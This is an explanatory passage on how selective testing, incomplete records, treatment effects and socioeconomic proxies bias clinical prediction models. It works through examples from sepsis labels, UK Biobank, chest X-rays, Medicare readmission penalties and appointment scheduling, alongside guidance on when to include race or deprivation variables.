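Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied what happens when doctors test some groups less than others and the data count every untested patient as healthy. Let y be 1 if a patient has the illness and 0 if not, and let t be 1 if a doctor tested for it and 0 if not. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) gives the resulting label as a product:

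label = y × t

If a label is positive only when a patient is both ill and tested, an ill patient whom nobody tested gets the same label as a healthy patient. Many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, use labels of this kind. Developers could train on tested patients alone, but the model might then apply only to the small share of patients whom doctors choose to test.

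Chang and colleagues use the term disparate censorship for any difference in testing rates between groups. Such a difference may be reasonable if one group is ill less often. Undertesting has a narrower meaning, that doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk.

The table gives a simple example in which an affluent group and a poor group have the same amount of illness, but doctors diagnose less of it in the poor group.

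| | Affluent group | Poor group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the illness | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed | 90 | 60 |
| Missed | 10 | 40 |
| True risk | 10% | 10% |
| Risk according to the record | 9% | 6% |

A model that fits this record perfectly predicts an average risk of 9% for affluent patients and 6% for poor patients, although the two groups are equally ill. A logistic regression with a yes-or-no variable for poverty would give that variable a weight of about −0.44, as if poverty protected people from the illness.

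The error matters most near a threshold. If, within each group, doctors miss the same share of cases at every level of risk, the model predicts 0.9 times the true risk for affluent patients and 0.6 times the true risk for poor patients. With a threshold of 10%, it flags affluent patients once their true risk reaches 11.1%, but poor patients only at 16.7%. Checking the model against the same records would not reveal this, because the predicted and recorded rates for the poor group are both 6%. Leaving poverty out of the model only partly corrects the error. If nothing else in the data distinguishes the groups, the model predicts 7.5% for everyone, which is still too low.

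The predictions can also distort later records. If the clinics share out 100 extra tests in proportion to predicted risk, the affluent group gets 60 and the poor group 40, although 40 of the 50 missed cases are in the poor group. The next version of the model is then trained on records that still omit more illness among the poor than among the affluent.

Chang and colleagues found that undertesting doesn't always damage a model's ranking of patients, but they could rule out damage only under restrictive conditions. If two groups have the same characteristics and the same risk, a model cannot distinguish them, so it ranks patients equally well in both, however unevenly doctors test them. Real groups are seldom so alike. In simulations with ten patient characteristics, a gap in AUC between groups emerged as doctors missed more cases in the higher-risk group. When doctors undertested the lower-risk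 group instead, the gap was at most 0.01, because that group had few cases to miss. A gap can also arise when the same symptoms indicate different risks in the two groups.

Poorer groups usually have the higher risk, so undertesting is likely to affect the group where it does more damage. However, the simulations assumed perfectly accurate tests and characteristics that fully determined who was ill. They also measured ranking, not calibration. In the 90-versus-60 example, the ranking within each group could be perfect even if the predicted risks for the poor were 40% too low.

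Chang and colleagues compared testing in 337,630 hospital admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients in Boston. Black patients were significantly less likely to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The study compared patients by race, not income. It did not adjust for how ill they were, so the difference in testing rates is disparate censorship but not necessarily undertesting.

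To measure undertesting directly, researchers need people whose blood was tested whether or not a doctor saw a reason, such as the UK Biobank volunteers, who gave blood when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results for 186,449 of these volunteers with their medical records. Among those with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record, as did 32% of those with reduced kidney function and 62% of those with anaemia.

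Illness can also go unrecorded after a test. Many of the volunteers who still had no record after several years had since had an abnormal result from their own doctor. Within a year of a first such result, 81% of those in the diabetic range had a diagnosis or prescription on record, but only 37% of those with reduced kidney function and 38% of those with anaemia did. Some of the rest may not have needed one, because a single abnormal value does not establish a diagnosis. When UK Biobank retested some of the unrecorded volunteers with anaemia, only 26% were still in the anaemic range.

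Jeong and colleagues also trained some models to predict recorded diagnoses and others, with the same inputs, to predict the results of enrolment blood tests. They used each model to select the 10% of undiagnosed people it ranked highest for testing. The models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with values in the disease range than the models trained on blood tests.

The social pattern differed from the one in the worked example. Among volunteers whose anaemia had not previously been recorded, doctors recorded it over the next five years 11 percentage points more often in the most deprived fifth of areas than in the least deprived fifth, and differences in severity did not explain this. For diabetes and kidney function, the simple comparison by deprivation showed no significant difference. British patients pay nothing to see a GP, and people in poor areas may go more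 often because they have more illnesses, which would give doctors more chances to order a blood test. UK Biobank's volunteers are also healthier and better off than the general population, so the study probably includes few poor people who avoid doctors. Developers therefore need to check whether the 90-versus-60 pattern holds for each illness and health system.

Affluent groups can also be overdiagnosed. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, give the example of thyroid and breast cancer, whose recorded rates depend on how hard doctors look for them. These rates are inflated in affluent communities, which already get plenty of screening. A health system that used a model trained on those rates to target screening would screen these communities even more, which would produce still more diagnoses.

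### Records that are thinner for poorer patients

Even when the label is right, a model may have less information about poor patients. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026), a review of 17 US studies, includes a single-site study of children with asthma by Juhn and colleagues (2022). The study used HOUSES, an index that infers a family's socioeconomic position from data about its home. The balanced error rate, the average of the false negative and false positive rates, was 1.35 times as high for children in the lowest socioeconomic quarter as for the other children. Relevant information was missing from the records of 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the better-off children.

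Razzano concludes that gaps in the records cause the bias. That is plausible, but the two figures show only that missing data and errors were both more common in the same group. Poorer children may also have had more severe or changeable asthma, which would be harder to predict even from complete records.

Gaps in a patient's records can cause errors in predicted risk. In a simple model with invented weights, the log-odds of an asthma attack next year are −2.5 plus 0.6 for every attack last year. A child who had three attacks has a risk of 33%. If two of them were treated in an emergency department whose records the clinic can't see, the model includes only one attack and predicts 13%. A child's record may have the same kind of gap if the family changed clinics after losing its insurance. Developers often fill gaps with the average value of other patients, but this fails if patients with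 gaps differ from the others.

Using only patients with complete records changes who is in the data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia at a New York medical centre. Patients in poor health, graded 4 on the anaesthetists' scale, had laboratory results on 5 times as many days as healthy patients, graded 1, and medication orders on nearly 7 times as many. Requiring plenty of data therefore selects for sick people, particularly those who get regular care.

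### Test orders and the doctor's suspicion

A doctor who orders a test usually has a reason, so the order is informative whatever the result. Jeong and colleagues, citing Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), note that clinicians order tests selectively, depending on symptoms, earlier diagnoses and contact with care. The timing is also informative, since a blood test at three in the morning suggests that someone was worried about the patient, unlike the same test at an annual check-up.

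A model that uses records of which tests a patient had can learn from the doctor's suspicion of disease as well as from the patient's health. In UK Biobank, among people with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 99% of those whose doctor had measured it in the year before enrolment already had diabetes on record, compared with 39% of the others. Jeong and colleagues could predict which people in the diabetic range had a record of diabetes with an AUC of 0.88, using information such as age, GP visits and prescriptions but no diagnosis codes.

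This can give a model predictors that have little to do with the outcome. *A bias evaluation checklist* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all statistically significant. All three are more common in the records of people who use a lot of health care.

A missing test can be ambiguous in a way that hurts poor patients. If a patient sees a doctor regularly, it usually means that the doctor saw no cause for concern, but if the patient rarely sees one, it may only mean that nobody looked. Suppose there are 1,000 affluent patients and 1,000 poor patients, and 100 in each group will die within a year, an outcome that records seldom miss. Doctors order a certain test for 80 of the 100 affluent patients who will die, but for only 50 of the 100 poor patients who will. In each group, they also order it for 100 of the 900 who will survive.

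| | Affluent group | Poor group |
|---|---|---|
| Die, tested | 80 | 50 |
| Die, not tested | 20 | 50 |
| Survive, tested | 100 | 100 |
| Survive, not tested | 800 | 800 |
| Risk of death if not tested | 2.4% | 5.9% |

A model whose only input is whether each person had the test predicts a 4.2% risk for everyone who did not. That is too high for affluent patients and too low for poor ones. The labels are correct and the records are complete. The error arises only because doctors order the test differently in the two groups.

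### Outcomes that treatment has already changed

Clinical prediction models are trained on outcomes that depend on the care patients received. If a treatment works, the patients who receive it have fewer bad outcomes, and the model associates lower risk with whatever characteristics distinguish them from other patients. Suppose affluent and poor patients would all have a 10% risk of a heart attack without statins, and statins prevent a quarter of heart attacks. If 80% of affluent patients and 40% of poor patients take statins, the recorded rates are 8% and 9%. A model trained on these records would predict a higher risk for poor patients, even though both groups would have the same risk without statins. PREVENT partly accounts for this by including current medication as a predictor, but this doesn't capture treatment that patients start later.

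Paulus and Kent describe a more dangerous case in intensive care, where doctors may use predicted mortality to judge whether further treatment is futile. Some hospitals treat patients less aggressively than others or provide poorer care, and more of their patients die. A model trained on pooled records from many hospitals assigns a higher risk of death to the types of patients seen at the hospitals with higher mortality. Doctors who rely on the model may withdraw treatment from such patients earlier, and the patients' deaths appear to confirm the prediction.

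An exaggerated risk harms patients if it leads doctors to give up on treating them, but it could help patients competing for a place in a care-management programme. Paulus and Kent call predictions polar when one end of the scale is always better for the patient, as with a score used to ration a scarce service.

Undertesting tends to lower the recorded risk of poor patients, while undertreatment tends to raise it. A model's deprivation weight combines both effects with any real effect of poverty on health. ASSIGN's equation, for example, does not show how much of its deprivation weight comes from each source. Missed diagnoses probably matter less for heart attacks and deaths than for anaemia or diabetes. But ASSIGN also counts procedures such as bypass surgery, which patients have only if a doctor refers them and a surgeon agrees to operate.

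### Insurance type in chest X-rays

*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, a 2020 study, predicted patients' insurance type from X-rays with an AUC of 0.70, but age alone did equally well. Most Medicare patients are old, and a network can estimate age from bones and joints, so the X-ray result may reflect age rather than finances.

In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained three types of neural network to tell public insurance (Medicaid or Medicare) from private insurance using frontal chest X-rays. They tried to rule out the two most obvious explanations for any difference, age and illness, by using only images labelled "no finding" from patients under 65. This left 36,255 images from a Boston hospital and 6,261 from Stanford. The best network reached an AUC of 0.70 in Boston and 0.68 at Stanford, and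 the other two ranged from 0.61 to 0.67. An AUC of 0.70 is well above chance, but far too weak to establish any one person's insurance.

When Chen and colleagues shuffled the insurance labels at random, the AUC fell to about 0.5. Models that used only age, race and sex reached 0.59 at most. A network trained only on white patients did almost as well in Boston (0.695) and somewhat worse in Stanford (0.65), where it had far fewer images. The signal was spread across the image. Blacking out any one of nine squares lowered the AUC only slightly, and a network that saw a single square still reached 0.59 to 0.64.

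These results don't establish where the signal comes from. Chen and colleagues think much of it is physical, reflecting nutrition, stress and other illnesses, and they point out that the clearest result came from a single hospital, where differences between sites can't be the cause. But they attribute Stanford's lower accuracy to its fewer and smaller images, so the comparison is weak evidence about hospitals. Even within one hospital, the equipment and the patient's position vary. The study included X-rays taken from the front and from behind, and hospitals typically take them from the front when a patient is too ill to stand.

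Illness may also remain a factor, because a patient with a normal chest X-ray can still be seriously ill. People under 65 generally qualify for Medicare through disability or kidney failure, and the study counted them as publicly insured. The age check may be incomplete too, because the researchers grouped patients into three age bands, the widest running from 1 to 39, and an X-ray may reveal age more precisely than that. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues suggested that networks may be "learning socioeconomic segregation itself". They changed "segregation" to "signals" in the version published in 2026, which is closer to the evidence.

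The study also did not test whether a network trained to detect disease uses the insurance signal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that it would, since social position and disease are associated. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Within the same hospital, the false positive rate differed significantly between insurance groups in 116 of 117 models. But people aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays of Medicare patients, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. Among patients in the same age band, the difference remained significant in only 18 models.

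Splitting the data by age leaves smaller groups, which makes real differences harder to detect. The median difference fell only from 0.089 to 0.063, but the difference expected by chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054. Age therefore seems to explain most of the gap between insurance groups, although the data could not rule out a small remaining effect of insurance or of the factors it stands in for.

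## Deciding whether a socioeconomic variable belongs in the model

A model's weight for deprivation can reflect both real illness and the effects of unequal care. Whether a developer should include the variable therefore depends on why it predicts the outcome and how people will use the prediction.

### Confounder, mediator and proxy

The same variable can play different parts in different causal questions. In the diagrams below, an arrow means that one thing influences another.

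A confounder influences both a predictor and the outcome, and so creates or distorts the association between them. Poorer people smoke more, and they also have more heart disease for reasons unrelated to smoking, such as damp housing or stressful work. A researcher who wants to know how much smoking damages the heart therefore has to deal with deprivation:

smoking ← deprivation → heart disease

A mediator lies on the causal path between a cause and its effect. A researcher who asks how much deprivation damages the heart finds smoking on that path:

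deprivation → smoking → heart disease

A proxy stands in for something that nobody measured. People who have a heart attack far from a hospital are more likely to die, but few datasets record the distance. If a region's deprived areas are also its remote ones, a deprivation index will predict deaths partly because it reflects access to a hospital. The dots mean that two things go together in the data, whatever the reason:

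deprivation ··· hospital access (not measured) → death from heart disease

An invented population shows why the distinction matters to someone studying causes.

| | Deprived group | Affluent group |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 36 of 300 develop heart disease (12%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Non-smokers | 42 of 700 (6%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| Everyone | 78 of 1,000 (7.8%) | 44 of 1,000 (4.4%) |

Smoking doubles the risk in each deprivation group. But a researcher who ignores deprivation will compare 44 cases among 400 smokers (11%) with 78 among 1,600 non-smokers (4.9%) and conclude that smoking multiplies the risk by 2.3. The excess is due to confounding, because most of the smokers are poor and deprivation also raises the risk. Deprivation multiplies the risk by 1.8 overall but by only 1.5 among people with the same smoking habits, since part of its effect comes through smoking. The researcher must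 therefore adjust for deprivation to estimate the effect of smoking, but leave smoking out of the model to estimate the whole effect of deprivation.

Someone building a prediction model needs neither figure. A model that uses only smoking predicts a risk of 11% for every smoker, which is too high for affluent smokers, whose risk is 8%, and too low for deprived smokers, whose risk is 12%. Adding deprivation would correct both predictions even if deprivation did no harm itself and were only a proxy for distance from a hospital.

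Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, make the same point about race. A 14-member American panel agreed on the guidance's 31 premises and recommendations through repeated rounds of voting. According to the panel, valid prediction requires only that an association is stable across similarly selected populations. A variable's weight in a valid model can even have the opposite sign to its causal effect, so the deprivation weight in a heart-risk score is not a measure of the harm that poverty does.

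Prediction modellers tend to use "confounder" more loosely, for anything that makes a predictor and an outcome go together for reasons other than the patient's health. Access to care is the usual example. People who can easily reach a hospital are more likely to have both a cholesterol test and a diagnosis of heart disease on record, so having the test predicts the diagnosis. This does not harm the predictions as long as the association holds.

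### When the association changes

Goodman, Goel and Cullen (2018), in *Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning*, give the example of an algorithm that predicts lung cancer better from discoloured teeth than from patients' self-reported smoking. It might predict well in one population and be useless in another with different diets or dental care.

Deprivation can fail in the same way at another hospital. Suppose that in one city the deprived districts are far from the cardiac unit, and 9% of their heart attack patients die, compared with 6% elsewhere. In a second city the unit is in the middle of the deprived district, and 6% die in every district. A model that learned the effect of deprivation in the first city will overstate the risk of deprived patients in the second by half. A model that used travel time instead would have stayed accurate there, provided that travel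 time was the real reason for the difference. When developers can measure what a proxy stands for, that measurement is usually the safer predictor.

A policy change can alter the association between a socioeconomic variable and risk even if no one's health changes. If a state opens Medicaid to people with somewhat higher incomes, the new members will on average be better off than the old ones, and a weight for Medicaid enrollment learned from the old members will overstate the new members' risk.

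The association between a socioeconomic variable and the outcome can also change because people act on the model. Suppose a hospital includes deprivation in a model that predicts emergency admissions, and gives the patients with the highest scores a dedicated nurse. If the nursing works, deprived patients will have fewer emergency admissions. When the model is retrained on the new data, it will give deprivation less weight, and those patients may lose the nursing that was keeping them well.

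Goodman and colleagues think that such problems call for causal reasoning. They imagine an algorithm that spares cancer patients further treatment if it predicts that they will soon die, in a population where minority patients have had poorer survival. Stopping treatment may be appropriate if these patients' tumours resist the drugs, but it would harm them again if their survival was poorer because doctors had treated them badly, and the survival figures could be identical in both cases. But Goodman and colleagues concede that insisting on a known causal pathway would make machine learning much less powerful, and they propose randomised trials as the test for models that nobody fully understands.

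The GUIDE panel asks for less. It thinks developers can usually recognise a spurious difference without a full causal account, by working out which way the known errors in the data would bias the result. Sharad Goel co-wrote both documents, so they probably differ more in emphasis than in principle.

### The dispute over hospital readmissions

Health policy experts have argued for years over the same problem in models that compare hospitals. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often within 30 days. According to *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a guide from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, it calculates an excess readmission ratio for each of six conditions and procedures, including heart failure and pneumonia. The ratio divides the hospital's predicted readmission rate by the rate expected of an average hospital with similar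 patients. The comparison accounts for patients' age and illness, and experts disagree about whether it should also account for poverty.

The National Academies' *Accounting for Social Risk Factors in Medicare Payment* (2017) sets out the arguments for and against adjusting for social risk. Supporters argue that hospitals can do little about their patients' poverty. Without adjustment, hospitals that serve poor patients pay more penalties, although they often have the least money, and every hospital has a reason to avoid poor patients. Opponents argue that hospitals should offset the effects of poverty through better care, and that adjustment would excuse those that don't.

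Both sides can be right about the same pair of hospitals. In this invented example, poverty adds 2 percentage points to the readmission rate at either hospital, and Hospital A's worse care adds 4.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor patients | 800, of whom 20% return | 200, of whom 16% return |
| Other patients | 200, of whom 18% return | 800, of whom 14% return |
| All patients | 19.6% | 14.4% |

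Without adjustment, the gap between the hospitals is 5.2 points, but 1.2 of those points come from Hospital A's mix of patients, not its care. A simple adjustment compares all the poor patients with all the others. Their rates are 19.2% and 14.8%, so poverty seems to add 4.4 points. Adjusting for that shrinks the gap to about 2.6 points, which hides more than a third of the difference caused by Hospital A's worse care. The estimate is wrong because most of the poor patients are in the worse hospital, which makes poverty a proxy for bad care.

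Comparing poor patients only with other patients of the same hospital avoids this. The difference is then 2 points in each hospital, and the adjusted gap is the correct 4. The National Academies committee considers this kind of adjustment less likely to hide differences in quality. But if both hospitals treat their poor patients worse than their other patients, the 2 points are the result of bad care, and the adjustment counts them as normal.

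The committee therefore insisted that any adjustment method be accompanied by published results for poor and better-off patients within each hospital, since only such reporting makes gaps between them visible. Its chair, Donald Steinwachs, said the purpose of adjustment was to "bring disparities to light", according to the National Academies' *Possible to Account for Disadvantaged Populations in Medicare’s Value-Based Payment Programs* (2016). The committee was not asked to recommend whether Medicare should adjust at all.

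Under the committee's conditions, a social variable should be related to the outcome, exist before care begins, and be neither a consequence of the quality of care nor something the hospital can manipulate. A patient's income before admission meets these conditions, but whether the patient saw a doctor in the week after discharge does not, because that partly depends on the hospital. The committee admits that many variables fall between these two examples.

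Congress chose a different solution. Since the 2019 fiscal year, Medicare has left each hospital's ratio as it was and changed what it compares the ratio with. It now groups hospitals by their share of patients who have both Medicare and full Medicaid benefits, most of whom are poor. The calculation for each condition, which the federal regulation reproduced on CustomsMobile sets out, is:

excess payment = base payment × admissions × (hospital's ratio − median ratio of its group) × neutrality modifier

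The modifier keeps Medicare's total savings the same as under the old method. Suppose a hospital admits 200 heart failure patients at $10,000 each and has a ratio of 1.06, while the median ratio in its group is 1.04. Without the modifier, its excess payments are $40,000. Under the old rule, which compared every hospital with a ratio of 1, they would have been $120,000. Medicare adds up the excess payments for all the conditions and converts the total into a percentage cut in all the hospital's base payments, capped at 3%.

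In fiscal year 2026, the average penalty was 0.33% at the hospitals with the largest share of patients on both programmes and 0.35% at those with the smallest, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*. These similar averages are weak evidence about the quality of care, because comparing hospitals within groups tends to produce them whether care is good or bad. If most hospitals that serve the poor discharged patients badly, the median for their group would rise, and only the worst of them would be penalised.

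The Society of General Internal Medicine's *Social Risk and Equity in Medicare's Mandatory Value Based Payment Programs* (2021) recommended the grouping only until someone found a better method, and suggested neighbourhood indices as the next step. The grouping is still in force, and Medicare has since added a measure of readmission after sepsis, which will affect payments later, according to the American Hospital Association.

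A hospital's staff would want a different model from Medicare's. A nurse at Hospital A deciding whom to call after discharge needs to know that a poor patient has a 20% chance of being readmitted, but doesn't need to know why to make that decision. Medicare is trying to judge the reasons for that risk, and a poverty variable that makes the nurse's forecast more accurate can hide them.

### Case managers in Chicago

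At the end of 2017, data scientists at the University of Chicago's hospitals began using three years of patient records to predict how long people would stay. According to Nordling in *A fairer way forward for AI in health care*, managers wanted to identify the patients who could go home soonest and give each a case manager to clear away obstacles to their discharge.

The team found that adding ZIP code to clinical data made the predictions more accurate. Patients from poor or mainly Black neighbourhoods stayed longer, so using the model would have directed case managers to whiter, richer and better-educated patients. Marshall Chin, a professor of health care ethics at the university, described the discovery in an interview for *How algorithms can create inequality in health care* (Wood, 2018). He said the analysts were horrified and took the matter to the hospital's diversity and equity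 committee, which then pressed for formal checks on new algorithms. Chin did not say how many patients the model would have affected.

ZIP code passed the usual statistical test because it made the predictions of length of stay more accurate. But using it was a problem because patients with short predicted stays got extra help. Suppose two patients have the same pneumonia and the same test results, and the hospital gives case managers to patients with a predicted stay below 3.5 days. Without ZIP code, the model predicts 3.3 days for both, and both get a case manager. With ZIP code, it predicts 3.0 days for the patient from a rich neighbourhood and 3.6 for the patient from a poor neighbourhood, so only the first gets a case manager.

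The team never established why patients from poor areas stayed longer. Nordling mentions two possibilities, that they arrived sicker or that doctors were less likely to prescribe the drugs they needed. ZIP code would be a proxy for severity of illness in the first case and for worse care in the second. The predictions would be equally accurate in both cases, and the hospital would have moved help away from the patients who had the most trouble getting home.

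Leaving out ZIP code would probably have solved only part of the problem. Poorer patients tend to have more long-term illnesses, so a model that uses those illnesses will still predict longer stays for them. A better target would be days of avoidable delay, which are closer to what a case manager can change. Rajkomar, Hardt, Chin and colleagues (2018) present the case as a thought experiment about an unnamed hospital in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*. One of their remedies is equal allocation, which gives each group a proportionate share of the help, possibly after allowing for differences in illness.

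### Double-booked appointments

Clinics lose money when patients miss appointments, so some double-book the patients whom software predicts won't turn up. According to *Prediction without intervention* (2026), past absences, long waits for an appointment, distance, age and insurance type recur as predictors across studies.

It is most efficient for the clinic to double-book the patients most likely to miss appointments. If two patients who each miss 40% of appointments share a slot, both will turn up, and one will have to wait, only 36% of the time. If each misses 10%, that will happen 81% of the time. But the burden of the absences falls on the patients who do come, because a patient from the first pair who attends has a 60% chance of finding the other one there, a risk that a patient booked alone doesn't face.

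Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied appointment scheduling at a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than other patients. Standard scheduling methods, which minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime and idle time, made Black patients wait about 30% longer. Changing the objective to minimise the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest removed the gap with little loss of efficiency. Methods that ignored race could not produce a schedule that was both fair and efficient. A clinic may therefore need to know which group a patient belongs to to prevent the harm, even if it leaves that information out of the prediction.

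The study compared racial groups, but the reasons it gives for the missed appointments are largely economic. According to a passage quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*, a schedule that gives Black patients worse slots would penalise them for the discrimination and socioeconomic conditions they have suffered. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* found that both missed imaging appointments and waits of more than an hour at a Toronto children's hospital varied with family income and the number of caregivers.

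Samorani points out in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* that the long waits caused by double-booking may also discourage patients and lead to more missed appointments. A later version of the model, trained on those absences, would rate the same patients as even more likely to miss appointments.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco examined a tool in the records system of the software company Epic that predicted missed appointments partly from ethnicity, body mass index and financial class. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, they rebuilt the model without any personal characteristics but concluded that this was not enough. The model still used earlier missed appointments, which a patient might have missed only because they could not get time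 off work.

They decided instead to use the predictions only in ways that help the patient. Twelve clinics adopted the revised model, and missed appointments fell by an average of 9% compared with the year before. There was no control group, so other changes may explain some of the fall. Trials support the general idea. *Prediction without intervention* cites a review of seven randomised trials and one non-randomised study that tested help for patients a model had selected. In the three trials of phone calls, the median result was that those patients missed appointments 0.61 times as often as others. In a 2023 study at MetroHealth in Cleveland, personal outreach to patients with a high predicted risk also improved attendance, most clearly among Black patients, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers use AI to improve access to clinics for minorities* (2023).

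Phone calls don't always reduce missed appointments. In *From prediction to practice*, a hospital called 274 patients whom its model had flagged as likely to miss an MRI scan, and 21.9% missed it, compared with 22.0% of 460 patients who got no call. Patients who answered missed fewer scans than those who didn't (18.4% and 26.7%), but this comparison is confounded in the strict sense, because a person with a settled life and a working phone is more likely both to answer and to attend.

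The argument for removing social variables is weaker when a high score leads only to a phone call. An English hospital trust bought an American model and used it to decide which patients to call first. The supplier had removed sex and ethnicity from the model because of worries about bias (*Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*). If this lowered the scores of patients who have trouble attending, it moved them down the call list. The threshold also matters, because calling only patients above a certain risk may miss people in some racial and ethnic groups (*External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*).

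### Decisions that ration and decisions that don't

Paulus and Kent generalise these cases by distinguishing polar predictions, where one end of the scale is always better for the patient, from non-polar ones. A polar prediction is positive if a high score brings something scarce, such as a transplant or a place in a care programme, and negative if it brings something unwelcome, such as involuntary commitment or an investigation for child abuse. In a non-polar decision, such as whether to take a statin or have a prostate biopsy, both too much and too little treatment can harm the patient, so the patient benefits from an accurate score rather than one that is too high or too low.

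Whether a deprivation variable helps or harms poor patients then depends on its sign and on what a high score leads to.

| What the model predicts | What staff do with a high score | Effect on poor patients if deprivation raises their score |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or stroke | Offer a statin | More of them get an offer, which is right if their risk is really higher |
| Need for complex care | Offer a place with a nurse | They get more of the places |
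| Length of stay | Give the case manager to someone else | They get less help |
| Missed appointment | Book a second patient into the slot | They wait longer |
| Missed appointment | Telephone the patient | They get more help |
| Death in intensive care | Consider stopping treatment | They may lose treatment that would have worked |

For non-polar decisions, Paulus and Kent would include race if it is an important predictor and other variables don't capture the difference. The GUIDE panel, whose chairs included both of them, turned this into a stricter rule that developers may include race only if its effect is statistically robust, independent of other characteristics they could obtain, and large enough to change the decision for some patients. ASSIGN's deprivation term appears to meet the last condition, since it moved the 61-year-old man in the earlier example across the Scottish threshold.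 The case for including the deprivation index in PREVENT is weaker because it barely changed accuracy in most studies.

For rationing, the panel instead says that the decision to include race should depend mainly on the goal of reducing disparities, and that an algorithm should neither worsen existing disparities nor ignore them. An accurate model can distribute a scarce service in the way that prevents the most illness overall and still do so unfairly.

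Paulus and Kent describe two ways to pursue fairness in rationing. One restricts the inputs, keeping out protected characteristics and their proxies and admitting only variables with a well-established causal link to the outcome. The other corrects the results instead, for example by using different thresholds for different groups. Paulus and Kent reject neither, and point out that people disagree about how large a difference between groups a fair society should accept.

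The panel admits that the line between the two kinds of decision is not always clear, because a decision about one patient's welfare becomes rationing once resources run short. The same estimate can also be used for both kinds of decision. For example, doctors use estimated kidney function to choose drug doses, where only accuracy matters, and to set priority for transplants, where patients compete. A developer may therefore have to decide separately for each use whether to include the variable, and reconsider when a hospital finds a new use.

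### The case for inclusion and the case against

The case for inclusion rests on a principle the panel calls "equal treatment for equal risk". The panel's main example is a model that predicts diabetes, built on the records of 1.1 million Americans with raised blood sugar. Black patients had about 35% higher risk than white patients, and a model without race underestimated their risk. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients would make up 31% of that quarter if the model left out race and 51% if it included race. Leaving race out would put some white patients ahead of Black patients at higher risk.

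The Scottish data support the same argument for deprivation. Leaving it out of SCORE2 treated rich and poor people unequally, because the model gave the same score to people with different risks.

One objection is that the recorded difference in risk between groups may be false. Adding a group variable can then make the model fit a faulty label more closely, which makes its decisions worse. The panel answers by looking at the direction of the error. Doctors probably miss more diabetes in disadvantaged groups, which would make those groups' recorded risk too low. If their recorded risk is still higher than other people's, missed diagnoses can't explain the excess.

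The test works for deprivation too, but it does not always favour inclusion. If poor patients have a higher recorded rate of an illness that doctors tend to miss among the poor, the real difference is probably at least as large. If their recorded rate is lower, as in the earlier example with 90 and 60 diagnoses, the model's weight on deprivation may only reflect missed cases, and including the variable would direct tests away from poor patients. Deaths are harder to interpret because undertreatment raises the death rate of poor patients, which can make the difference in underlying risk look larger than it is.

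Another reply, which the panel accepts, is that more accurate predictions may bring only modest benefits to patients. The people whose treatment changes are near the threshold, where the benefits and burdens of treatment almost balance. Suppose that doctors prescribe statins from a 10% risk because the benefit just balances the burdens at that level, and that statins prevent a quarter of events. Treating 1,000 people with a true risk of 10% prevents 25 events, so the burdens are equivalent to 25 events. Treating 1,000 deprived people whose score is 8% but whose true risk is 11.1% prevents about 28. After subtracting the burdens, the net gain is equivalent to preventing about 3 events per 1,000 people, well below the 28 events prevented.

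That argument fails if the health service has set the threshold higher to save money or doctors' time. Treatment would then do people just below the threshold much more good than harm, so they would lose a lot by being missed. The decision would also be a form of rationing.

The argument against including a socioeconomic variable is that it makes worse outcomes look normal. Once a model predicts that poor patients will do badly, nobody has to ask why they do, and a hospital where more of them die can say it performed as expected. Opponents of adjusting readmission rates make this argument. The National Academies committee also lists, among the risks of adjustment, the impression that different populations are held to different standards.

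This objection is strongest when people use the prediction as a benchmark, as Medicare does, or as a reason to give up on a patient. It is much weaker when a high score leads to more care. A doctor who prescribes a statin to a deprived patient because of an ASSIGN score is acting to lower that patient's risk, not accepting it as normal. Removing the variable would leave the risk unchanged and take away the prompt to act. If a health system also publishes unadjusted outcomes separately for deprived and affluent patients, the difference stays visible whatever the model includes.

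The GUIDE panel opposes using race in prediction models in general, with exceptions where omitting it would harm people of colour. It was concerned that including race encourages doctors to see racial differences as biological, breaks the principle of judging people as individuals, and may damage trust, though it acknowledges that it knows of no direct evidence of damage to trust. The guidance records what experts agreed by majorities of at least 75%, and the panel did not specify how much accuracy would justify an exception.

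### What carries over from race to socioeconomic status

Much of the guidance on race applies unchanged to socioeconomic variables, including the distinctions between prediction and causation and between rationing and other decisions, and the advice to check the label and the performance in each group. The reluctance to use race applies less well, because poverty, bad housing and lack of transport can damage health themselves, while race affects health only through racism or as a stand-in for other things, such as income. The panel recommends that developers make more routine use of the variables for which race is a proxy, including social determinants of health.

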